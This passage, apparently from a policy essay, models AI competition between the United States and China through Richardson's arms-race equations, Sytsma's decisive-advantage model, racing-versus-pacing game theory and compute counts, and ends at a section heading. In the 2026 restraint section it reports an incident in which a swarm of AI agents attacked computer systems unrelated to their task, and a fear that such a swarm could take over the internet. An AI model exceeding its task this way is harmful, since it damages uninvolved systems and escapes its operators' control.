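In the worked examples so far, a side's existing AI has always slowed its further build-up. Some writers expect the income and research help from existing AI to outweigh this fatigue, so that a leading country might pull further ahead however hard its rival responds.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases a policy on this prospect. He argues that if China cannot get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models, at least for a while. Since AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He presents this only as a possibility, and his company competes with the Chinese developers that chip controls restrict. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects self-improving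 AI to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the question of whether AI will separate nations as the Industrial Revolution did, but leaves it open.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises this "durable lead assumption", arguing that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure but no lasting lead in capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI which would overwhelm a rival that has today's systems may not overwhelm one that is only slightly behind. Much of this disagreement concerns the own-level coefficient n in Richardson's equations.

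### Richardson's equations without the brake

For two identical sides, with n in place of −a, the equations are:

dx/dt = ky + nx + g

dy/dt = kx + ny + g

Adding them shows how the total grows, and subtracting them shows what happens to the difference between the two sides:

d(x + y)/dt = (n + k)(x + y) + 2g

d(x − y)/dt = (n − k)(x − y)

The reaction coefficient k makes the two sides' combined total grow faster but narrows the gap between them, because the side that is behind faces the larger rival and so reacts more.

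When k is 0.1, the outcome depends on n. If n is below −0.1, the levels settle. If n is between −0.1 and 0.1, the levels rise without limit while the difference between them closes. If n is above 0.1, the levels and the difference both grow. The table shows one example of each case, with g = 2 as before, A starting at 12 units and B at 8.

| Own-level coefficient n | A after ten years | B after ten years | Difference | Ratio of A to B |
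|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| −0.05 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 0.9 | 1.02 |
| +0.2 | 333.5 | 322.7 | 10.9 | 1.03 |

The runaway at n = +0.2 passes Richardson's test for stability, ab > kl, because a and b are both −0.2 and their product, 0.04, is greater than kl, which is 0.01. The test works only if a and b are positive, as Faria and Martynyuk specify when they set out the equations. If n can be positive, stability also requires the two sides' own-level coefficients to add up to less than zero.

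At n = −0.05, each side would level off at 2/0.05 = 40 units if the other did not exist, and only the rivalry removes that limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same pattern among AI laboratories, except that they pass on improvements to one another instead of reacting out of fear. His measure compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If this measure is 0.7 within each of two identical labs, the effect of any advance fades because the measure is below one. But if each lab also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, the combined figure is 1.1, and advances build on one another.

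Burtsev also argues that n might not stay positive, because progress within any one research approach gets harder as the approach nears its limits. In his reference scenario, the difficulty doubles by the halfway point and is five times the original at four-fifths of the way. Feedback that compounds at first can therefore die out later, unless a breakthrough opens a new approach.

### The difference and the ratio

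Even at n = +0.2, where A's lead grows from 4 units to 10.9, A falls from having 1.5 times as much as B to 1.03 times as much. The total grows at n + k and the difference only at n − k, so A's lead as a share of the total shrinks at a rate of at least 2k, or 0.2 a year, whatever the value of n. Richardson's equations therefore cannot produce lasting dominance if both sides have the same coefficients and react to each other.

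Unequal coefficients change this only partly. If n is 0.2 for A and zero for B, and each still reacts to the other at 0.1, the ratio of A's level to B's settles at about 2.4. The ratio could grow without limit only if B stopped reacting to A altogether.

A ratio can also widen if growth is faster than exponential. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same percentage rate. But if growth itself speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger economy pulls away. Ord's paper describes both possibilities with one equation:

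dx/dt = cx^r

Here c sets the pace and r determines the kind of growth. When r is 1, growth is exponential, as with a constant positive n. When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with the level. If r is 2 and c is 0.005, and A and B again start at 12 and 8 but no longer react to each other, A has 30 units after ten years and B has 13.3. After fifteen years A has 120 and B has 20, and the ratio of A to B has risen from 1.5 to 6.

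Less than two years later, A's level becomes infinite under the equation. Ord takes such results as a sign that something outside the equation will interrupt the growth first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's contribution to AI research is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

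Forethought's essay also explains why a country might fail to outgrow the world even with such growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries traded freely with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which, according to the essay, is possible only with a large, well-coordinated effort.

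### Sytsma's three gaps

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of the American research organisation RAND models a widening ratio between two economies. He assumes that AGI has arrived and can do any job a person can. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead feeds on itself so strongly that no feasible policy lets the follower catch up on the timescale that matters. This is an advantage in resources, and Sytsma does not claim that the leader could or would use it to coerce anyone.

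The model tracks three gaps between leader and follower. The technology gap, Δx, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, Δh, measures how much more computing infrastructure the leader has. Each gap is a difference between natural logarithms, so 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

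Three equations govern the gaps:

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

In the technology equation, β represents learning by doing. An economy that uses more AI gathers more data and experience with which to improve it. This learning comes only from AI that is running, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. The coefficient λx is the effect of the technology gap on itself. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. It is positive if better AI speeds up research enough for the lead to widen itself, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

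In the deployment equation, ρ reflects that better AI is worth using more widely. The coefficient λz is negative because the leader runs out of new uses while the follower adopts existing ones, and τ slows a leader that tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. In the hardware equation, μ measures how strongly a lead in income, Δy, turns into a lead in hardware, which erodes at the rate λh. The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a temporary head start.

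Once the head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps close when two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0

λxλz > βρ

The first condition means that the gaps' combined effect on themselves is damping. The second compares that damping with the feedback between technology and deployment. Suppose λx = −0.14, λz = −0.2 and β = ρ = 0.2. Each gap would shrink on its own, but βρ is 0.04 and λxλz is only 0.028, so each round of feedback is about 1.4 times as large as the last, and the lead grows.

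The lead grows slowly, however. If the leader starts 28% ahead in both technology and deployment, and investment adjusts quickly, its income is about 1.65 times the follower's at first and 2.6 times after twenty years. With β and ρ at 0.15, the gaps shrink, but the leader still has 1.4 times the follower's income after twenty years. An observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart from the first few years alone.

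The equations have the same form as Richardson's, with −λx and −λz in place of a and b, and β and ρ in place of k and l. But here the leader's technology and deployment reinforce each other, whereas Richardson's feedback is between two rivals. The follower never becomes alarmed and catches up at a fixed rate, which is part of λx and λz. If a growing gap frightened the follower into working harder, λx and λz would become more negative as the gap grew, and the lead might stop widening.

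In Richardson's equations, if both sides had an n of 0.2 and no reaction or grievance terms, they would grow by the same percentage and the log gap would not change. A positive λx therefore requires a much stronger assumption than the absence of a brake on growth. The leader's percentage growth rate must exceed the follower's by more and more as the gap widens.

### Reinvestment in hardware

A shortage of chips or electricity might seem to help the follower by holding back the leader's deployment. Sytsma shows that it can instead protect the lead. When hardware is scarce, the gap widens if:

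βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Higher income pays for more hardware, the extra hardware runs more AI, and experience with that AI improves the technology, which raises income again. The follower has less income to invest, so it cannot escape the shortage as quickly.

To continue the example, suppose λx = −0.14, β = 0.2 and λh = −0.2. The gap then widens if μ exceeds about 0.082. Sytsma scales μ so that 0.003 corresponds to investing an extra 0.3% of national output a year in AI infrastructure, and 0.1 to investing 10%, as in a wartime mobilisation. The leader would therefore need to invest about 8% of its output to widen the gap. If learning by doing were stronger, with β at 0.5, about 4.4% would be enough.

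If companies take years to build the factories and other capital that better AI makes worthwhile, income gaps open up later, but the danger remains. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment does not change the conditions under which the technology and deployment gaps widen.

### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges:

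| Coefficient | Effect it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Deployment on technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Hardware shortage on deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Sytsma based the range for λz on the spread of smartphones and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He found no historical precedent for β and ρ, so their ranges run from no effect to a dominant one. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly.

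The gaps closed in about 21% of the runs and widened in the other 79%. In 51% of all runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. At that ratio, a leader investing 10% of its income in hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower earns in ten. In the 28% of runs where the gap widened more slowly, the leader was on average only 30% richer after twenty years.

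A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With quick investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one. The share in which the gaps closed barely changed, because the size of a lead in linear equations doesn't affect whether it grows. This result is therefore not evidence that a small lead in real AI would last as long as a large one.

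The 79% also does not mean that a widening lead is likely. λx is drawn uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight start with a positive λx, which assumes that the technology lead feeds itself. These runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Only about one in eighteen of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware produced 80 of those gaps, and feedback between technology and deployment alone produced only two, because growing deployment usually ran into a shortage of hardware.

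The upper limit of 0.50 deserves particular scrutiny. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by 1.4 log units a year, equivalent to a doubling every six months. He supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader alone, that half of software progress matters for the quality of its technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying by the follower:

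0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This number is how much the log gap would widen each year, which φ measures. Sytsma uses it for λx, which multiplies the existing gap. Starting from a log gap of 0.25, a steady widening of 0.5 a year would put the leader's technology about 190 times ahead after ten years, which would already be extraordinary. With λx at 0.5 and no other influences, the log gap would grow exponentially to 37, a lead of more than ten million billion times. The calculation does not support including values of λx near 0.5.

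The two other routes do not depend on this calculation. Sytsma built a scenario to show that dominance is possible without an intelligence explosion. In it, every lead fades quickly, with λx, λz and λh all at −0.2. He set β and ρ at 0.9, so βρ was about twenty times λxλz, and the leader's income still pulled far ahead. The logic is sound, but the result depends on two coefficients for which there is no evidence.

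### Stopping a lead from widening

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do. He took each run that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader's income passed five times the follower's, and changed some coefficients. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and its ability to expand hardware. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", limits the spread of the leader's AI in other countries, mainly by cutting ρ by a fifth.

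The share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 was:

| Policy and strength | λx positive | λx negative |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 67% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting sooner helped most where λx was positive. In those runs, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, but 12% of the time if it acted at the fivefold mark. Sytsma concludes from results like these that timing may matter more than strength, and that a follower that waits for proof of a widening lead may wait too long. His figures for runs with a negative λx fit that conclusion less well. In those runs, which numbered only about 80, strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial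 at the same moment, and starting strong denial somewhat earlier made little difference.

The results are poor where λx is positive partly because the policies he chose are small. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.5, so denial rarely makes it negative. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would work better in the model, but nobody knows what that policy would be or whether the leader would tolerate it.

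In the real dispute over chips, the country that is ahead imposes the controls. In Sytsma's model, controls that stopped a follower from catching up would push λx and λh towards zero and make the lead more durable, which is close to what Amodei hopes for. Richardson's equations and Sytsma's can therefore give different results for the same policy. In the earlier example, B's resentment cancelled the controls' effect on the resting point, but the follower in Sytsma's model has no resentment.

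### Sytsma's assumptions

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that feedback through deployment is weaker while people still do much of the work. If it were half as strong, the lead in the example with β = ρ = 0.2 would at first close instead of widening, because 0.02 is less than 0.028. It might begin to widen only once AI did most of the work, though feedback from AI to AI research could still widen it sooner.

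The equations are also linear, with constant coefficients. Sytsma notes that if a follower caught up faster when it was further behind, the gap would become very large but finite instead of widening forever. For example, if a technology gap fed its own growth at a rate of 0.1 a year, but the catch-up rate rose by 0.05 for each log unit of the gap, the gap would stop widening at 2 log units, a lead of about 7.4 times. In a later report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) finds that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it. This could help a follower, although the leader may have advanced further by then.

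The model also leaves out alliances, trade in goods between the two economies, and the possibility that a leader loses control of its AI. Sytsma therefore says his results depend on AI systems reliably doing what their operators intend. If a leader had to slow its research because its systems were becoming hard to control, its λx would be lower, and the follower might catch up without doing anything differently.

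## The case for modelling choices instead of reactions

A country that slowed its research for fear of losing control of its AI would be making a decision, but neither Sytsma's equations nor Richardson's include decisions. In both, fixed coefficients determine how each side builds, so a side can change its mind only if someone changes a coefficient from outside the model. Some economists and political scientists therefore use game theory, the study of how people choose when each person's result depends on what the others do. The players in these models look ahead and hold back if that serves them better.

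Richardson saw the limitation himself. According to Smith, he called the equations "merely" a description of people who do not stop to think (*Arms and Insecurity*, p. 12). But he also thought that governments before 1914 had behaved much like that. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that foreign politics "had then a rather machine-like quality", between the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man.

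In his 1951 article, Richardson modelled restraint as another constant, "submissiveness", alongside each country's defence coefficient and its objection to cost. A country in the model never decides how submissive to be by predicting what will happen next.

### Contests for a new technology

Choice matters more when states compete to invent something than when they add to what they have. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, point out that the first state to master a powerful technology may gain a sudden, large advantage, whereas one more warship shifts the balance only slightly. A growing stockpile wastes money and may lead to war, but a new technology can cause a disaster while its makers are still developing it. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the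 atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. A state has more control over the risk of such a disaster than over the outbreak of war, because it can work more slowly and carefully if it accepts that a rival may finish first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was an early model of this trade-off. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the best performance is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, each of two states has a research capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work takes away from performance, which is x − s, and the first state's chance of winning is:

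P = e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) ÷ (e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) + e^(m(x₂ − s₂)))

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves a state's odds of winning. The winner uses the technology and succeeds with probability s. Otherwise, a disaster hurts both states equally. A state receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins and succeeds, where η measures the enmity between them.

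Under these payoffs, two states that know they are equally capable each choose s = 2/(mη), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With η = 0.8 and m = 5, each chooses 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If m doubles to 10, safety falls to 0.25 and disaster comes three times in four, because each state has more to gain from reducing safety and more to fear from a rival that does. Halving the enmity to 0.4, with m back at 5, would remove the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, although what the states know about each other also matters. These results don't depend on how many arms either side has, whereas a reaction coefficient responds only to that.

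### Fudenberg and Koh's model

The states in that model choose once and get nothing until someone wins, whereas AI companies earn money along the way and can change speed whenever they like. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, build these features into a model of two firms and ask when the firms would slow down without a government making them.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds and never falls. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1. (Fudenberg and Koh call this speed g, which Richardson used for grievance.) There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster may strike at any time, and the risk may rise with its distance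 from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival at A′ earns profit at the rate:

e^(αA − βA′)

Here α is how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how much its rival's progress lowers it. Development has no direct cost. Each firm wants to maximize its total future profit, with later profit discounted.

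The model therefore includes two differences between AI and weapons from the start. First, capability earns money, and nothing like Richardson's fatigue slows a firm down. Second, because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance equally, whereas two navies that both double in size have the same balance as before and twice the upkeep.

Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.1, v = 0.5 and the discount rate is 30% a year, values taken from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations and spread over ten years. Suppose also that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of safety gives up half a unit of capability a year. If it slows alone, its annual profit growth is 10 percentage points lower (0.5 × 0.2). If its rival slows too, the rival does it less harm, and its growth is only 5 points lower (0.5 × 0.1).

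These two costs divide the possibilities into three regions. In general they are (1 − v)α for slowing alone and (1 − v)(α − β) for slowing together. The table gives the value to each firm, in years of its current profit, when both start level at the threshold:

| Risk of disaster a year when above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4.0 | racing only |
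| 9% | 3.4 | 4.0 | racing or pacing |
| 12% | 3.1 | 4.0 | pacing only |

At 3%, the firms lose more than they gain by slowing, even if both do it. An agreement to pace would fail because a firm that broke it and raced would face the same risk as in a joint race and earn at least as much.

At 9%, firms benefit from slowing only if both do it. Two firms that race from the threshold have a 59% chance of disaster within ten years, and both would be better off pacing. But a firm that slows while a level rival races on does not reduce the danger, because the rival is then above the threshold. A firm with a small lead could reduce the danger for a while. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, where risk rises with distance, a leader that slows ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. The outcome in this region depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

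At 12%, the danger is large enough that a leader gains by slowing temporarily even if its rival never slows, so a race in which neither firm ever slows can no longer last.

In the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may race a little further above the threshold before it stops and waits. Once its rival and safety have both caught up, the two firms advance together at the same speed as safety. If the threshold is too far behind, however, waiting is not worthwhile. At a 9% risk, two level firms do better to stop if safety can catch up within about fifteen months, and to race on if it would take longer. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If v were 0.8, the two costs would fall to 4% and 2%. Pacing would then be possible at a 3% risk, and permanent racing would be impossible at 9%.

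In this model, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each paces as long as the other has done so, and races forever after any breach. The prospect of a strong response can therefore keep both firms slow, whereas in Richardson's equations a strong response to the rival speeds both sides up. Richardson's equations also give a single path for any set of coefficients and starting levels, so they cannot represent the middle region, where the same conditions allow either a race or a truce.

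The model assumes that each firm sees the other's capability as it develops, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. It also assumes that firms care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. That would require both governments to value AI roughly as a firm values profit, with each gaining overall when both advance. A government that cared only about its lead would have α equal to β, so it would gain nothing from joint progress.

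### Racing without a reason to race

Even in the middle region, a firm that races against a racing rival acts in its own interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that this is clearly true of AI. She distinguishes people racing from a situation that rewards racing. People can race even when the situation doesn't reward it, just as chess champions could play fiercely at an event where all the prizes were for checkers.

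Grace compares AI development to rival cities each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city learns nothing about what is inside by watching its neighbours pull in their horses, and having the largest horse may be the worst outcome. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down.

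Her argument resembles the 12% row of the table, but she also questions whether the prize is good for the winner at all. Her conclusion depends on how great the danger is, and she gives no estimate of it. A city confident of treasure would be right to pull. The argument is strongest against someone who accepts that the risk is high but still treats a rival's speed as enough reason to match it.

### Calls for restraint in 2026

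In 2026 many people in the AI race said they wanted to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Anthropic's chief executive joined them on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

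The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). This is roughly how firms in the middle region would behave, each willing to slow if the others do. But a lab can endorse a slower pace without committing to one. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first step unilaterally. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but they do not slow it themselves.

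Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and that the industry should not police itself. Fudenberg and Koh's model strengthens this objection because its leader waits while the rival catches up, whereas Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

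The disagreement is now about China. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit on self-improving AI among the principles Amodei proposed for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

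In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

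These agreements limit how the two countries use AI or handle accidents, but not how fast they develop it. The United States was also tightening its chip controls at the time, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new curbs among the threats to the truce. Both governments are evidently willing to discuss restraint, but neither has slowed down yet.

### The defence of reaction rules

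Defenders of Richardson's approach can reply that the choice models assume their players know too much. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know α, β, where the threshold is, and the risk at every distance above it. Real companies and governments disagree about all of these. If one firm believes the risk is 3% and the other believes it is 12%, the first will see no reason to pace, whatever the second offers. Trump and Amodei disagree in this way over whether the dangers are exaggerated. Nobody can say which row of the table describes real AI, and nobody has measured k or l in Richardson's model either.

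Large organisations also tend to follow rules. Smith notes that the behaviour in Richardson's equations may come from bureaucratic rules of thumb as easily as from rational calculation. Britain's two-navy standard was such a rule, and the AI Action Plan's instruction to track rivals' use of AI comes close to one.

Something similar may happen in public debate. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how American officials, Chinese state media and people online in both countries discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained a strong model on Nvidia chips weakened to comply with American export controls. American officials took its success as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the blockade had failed and that China should innovate on its own. Like Arbel and Tokson, Liu and Widder conclude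 that talk of a race reinforces itself. In their account, it does so by justifying restrictions as well as spending. If so, each side may respond to the other almost automatically, even though every official involved thinks before acting.

But a good fit to Richardson's equations does not prove that states are reacting without thinking. In *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, Lowe and Alcock (1969) found that the equations described the escalation in Vietnam when they used casualties in place of arms spending. They did not confirm their broader hypothesis that undeclared wars are less calculated and more irrational than declared ones. According to Smith, Michael Intriligator derived Richardson-type equations in 1975 from the best strategies for a nuclear war, so calculating players can produce a reaction rule. Such players would revise their rule when the dangers or rewards changed,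 whereas Richardson's coefficients would stay the same.

Richardson's own data also suggest that a decision could have changed the course of the arms race. The line through his pre-war figures reaches zero growth at a combined budget of £194 million, and the four countries spent £199 million in 1909. If the equations were right, a joint cut of just over £5 million that year, less than 3% of the total, would have made military spending fall instead of rise. The equations do not show whether the four governments could have agreed on the cut.

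## What to measure: compute, spending or capability

Richardson fitted his equations to yearly arms budgets, while Intriligator's version uses the same algebra to follow a stock of weapons. A budget that has stopped growing can still pay for new ships, so the fleet may keep growing. If the four countries in Richardson's data had jointly cut arms spending in 1909, their existing ships would have stayed in service and their shipyards would have kept adding to them.

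The choice of state variable is even wider for AI. It could be compute, spending or capability, and estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from about 3% to more than a hundredfold, depending on what the analyst measures.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount held at one moment, such as a fleet or a country's installed chips. A flow is an amount per year, such as a naval budget or a year's chip production. When a flow levels off, the stock keeps growing until yearly losses match yearly additions.

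Suppose that x in the worked example is yearly spending, that each unit of spending buys one unit of arms, and that both sides start from nothing:

| Years | Spending per year | Arms held, if none wear out | Arms held, if 20% a year wear out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 57 | 30 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 151 | 45 |

By year 20 the budgets have almost settled, so judged by spending, the race looks nearly over. But if weapons never wear out, each side's stock has more than doubled since year 10 and is still growing by nearly 10 units a year. If a fifth of the weapons wear out each year, the stock settles at 50 units, but later than the budgets do.

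AI chips lose their value faster than battleships did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, chips bought four years ago provide about a quarter of the computing power the same money would buy today, so a country's stock of computing power depends heavily on its latest purchases.

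If production is any guide, those purchases are far more unequal than the stocks. The Hudson Institute reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American production in 2026 will equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and the Chinese company Huawei's will equal 62,000 to 160,000. American production would then be 43 to 111 times Huawei's, whereas estimates put the compute the United States already has at 6 to 9 times China's.

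A fair measure of the chips each country adds has to include China's imports, legal or not, and leave out the chips that American companies sell abroad. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, point out that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. If we counted production alone, the ratio of the stocks would appear to climb quickly. For example, if the United States doubled its stock in a year and China added chips in proportion to Huawei's higher figure, the ratio would go from 9:1 to about 15:1.

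### Counting compute

Compute is the nearest thing in AI to a count of warships. Chips are physical objects with known speeds, and only a few companies make the best ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 and thinks it is widening. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and projects a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027 unless American policy tightens.

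Rented machines may explain part of the difference between Rhodium and Parrack, because Rhodium includes them in China's total. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* cites an estimate that they supply about a quarter of China's compute. If so, leaving them out would turn Rhodium's ratio of 7 to 1 into more than 9 to 1. That is enough to account for the whole gap, though the two may also differ for other reasons.

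It is often unclear which country's total should include a data centre's compute. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also helps Chinese models spread. In a chip count, such a data centre is included in the American total even while it runs a Chinese model. The American government also has incomplete information. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas.

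Smuggled chips are harder still to count. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch AI estimated smuggling in H100 equivalents. Comparing the two figures requires an assumption about how much computing each watt provides, which varies between chip generations.

Even among legal chips, how many of one type equal another depends on the task. The Institute for Progress compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, with the older H200. The Blackwells' advantage was 1.5 times in training, but for running finished models it ranged from almost none to fivefold, depending on the workload. A stock of 100,000 H200s is therefore equivalent to about 67,000 Blackwells for training, and to between 20,000 and nearly 100,000 for running finished models.

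National totals are also a poor measure of what one laboratory can do. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, China probably has enough chips to match the largest American training runs despite its overall disadvantage. The leading run at the time used about 100,000 chips. CSIS expects a single run to need millions by 2030 if current trends continue, and the national total would then matter more.

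Chips also need electricity, and there China has the advantage. According to the Hoover Institution essay, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, and the United States roughly 200. For now China is short of chips rather than power, so if it could get more chips, it could probably put them to use quickly.

A compute estimate can go out of date with one change of policy, such as the November rule on overseas data centres that Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, discusses. Rhodium's scenarios for the ratio of American to Chinese compute show how much such decisions, and the growth of China's own chip industry, could change it:

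| American policy | 2027 | 2030, with weak growth in Chinese chip output | 2030, with strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows China to rent compute from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforces strict controls on rental, smuggling and exports | 12 | 17 | 5 |

### Adding up spending

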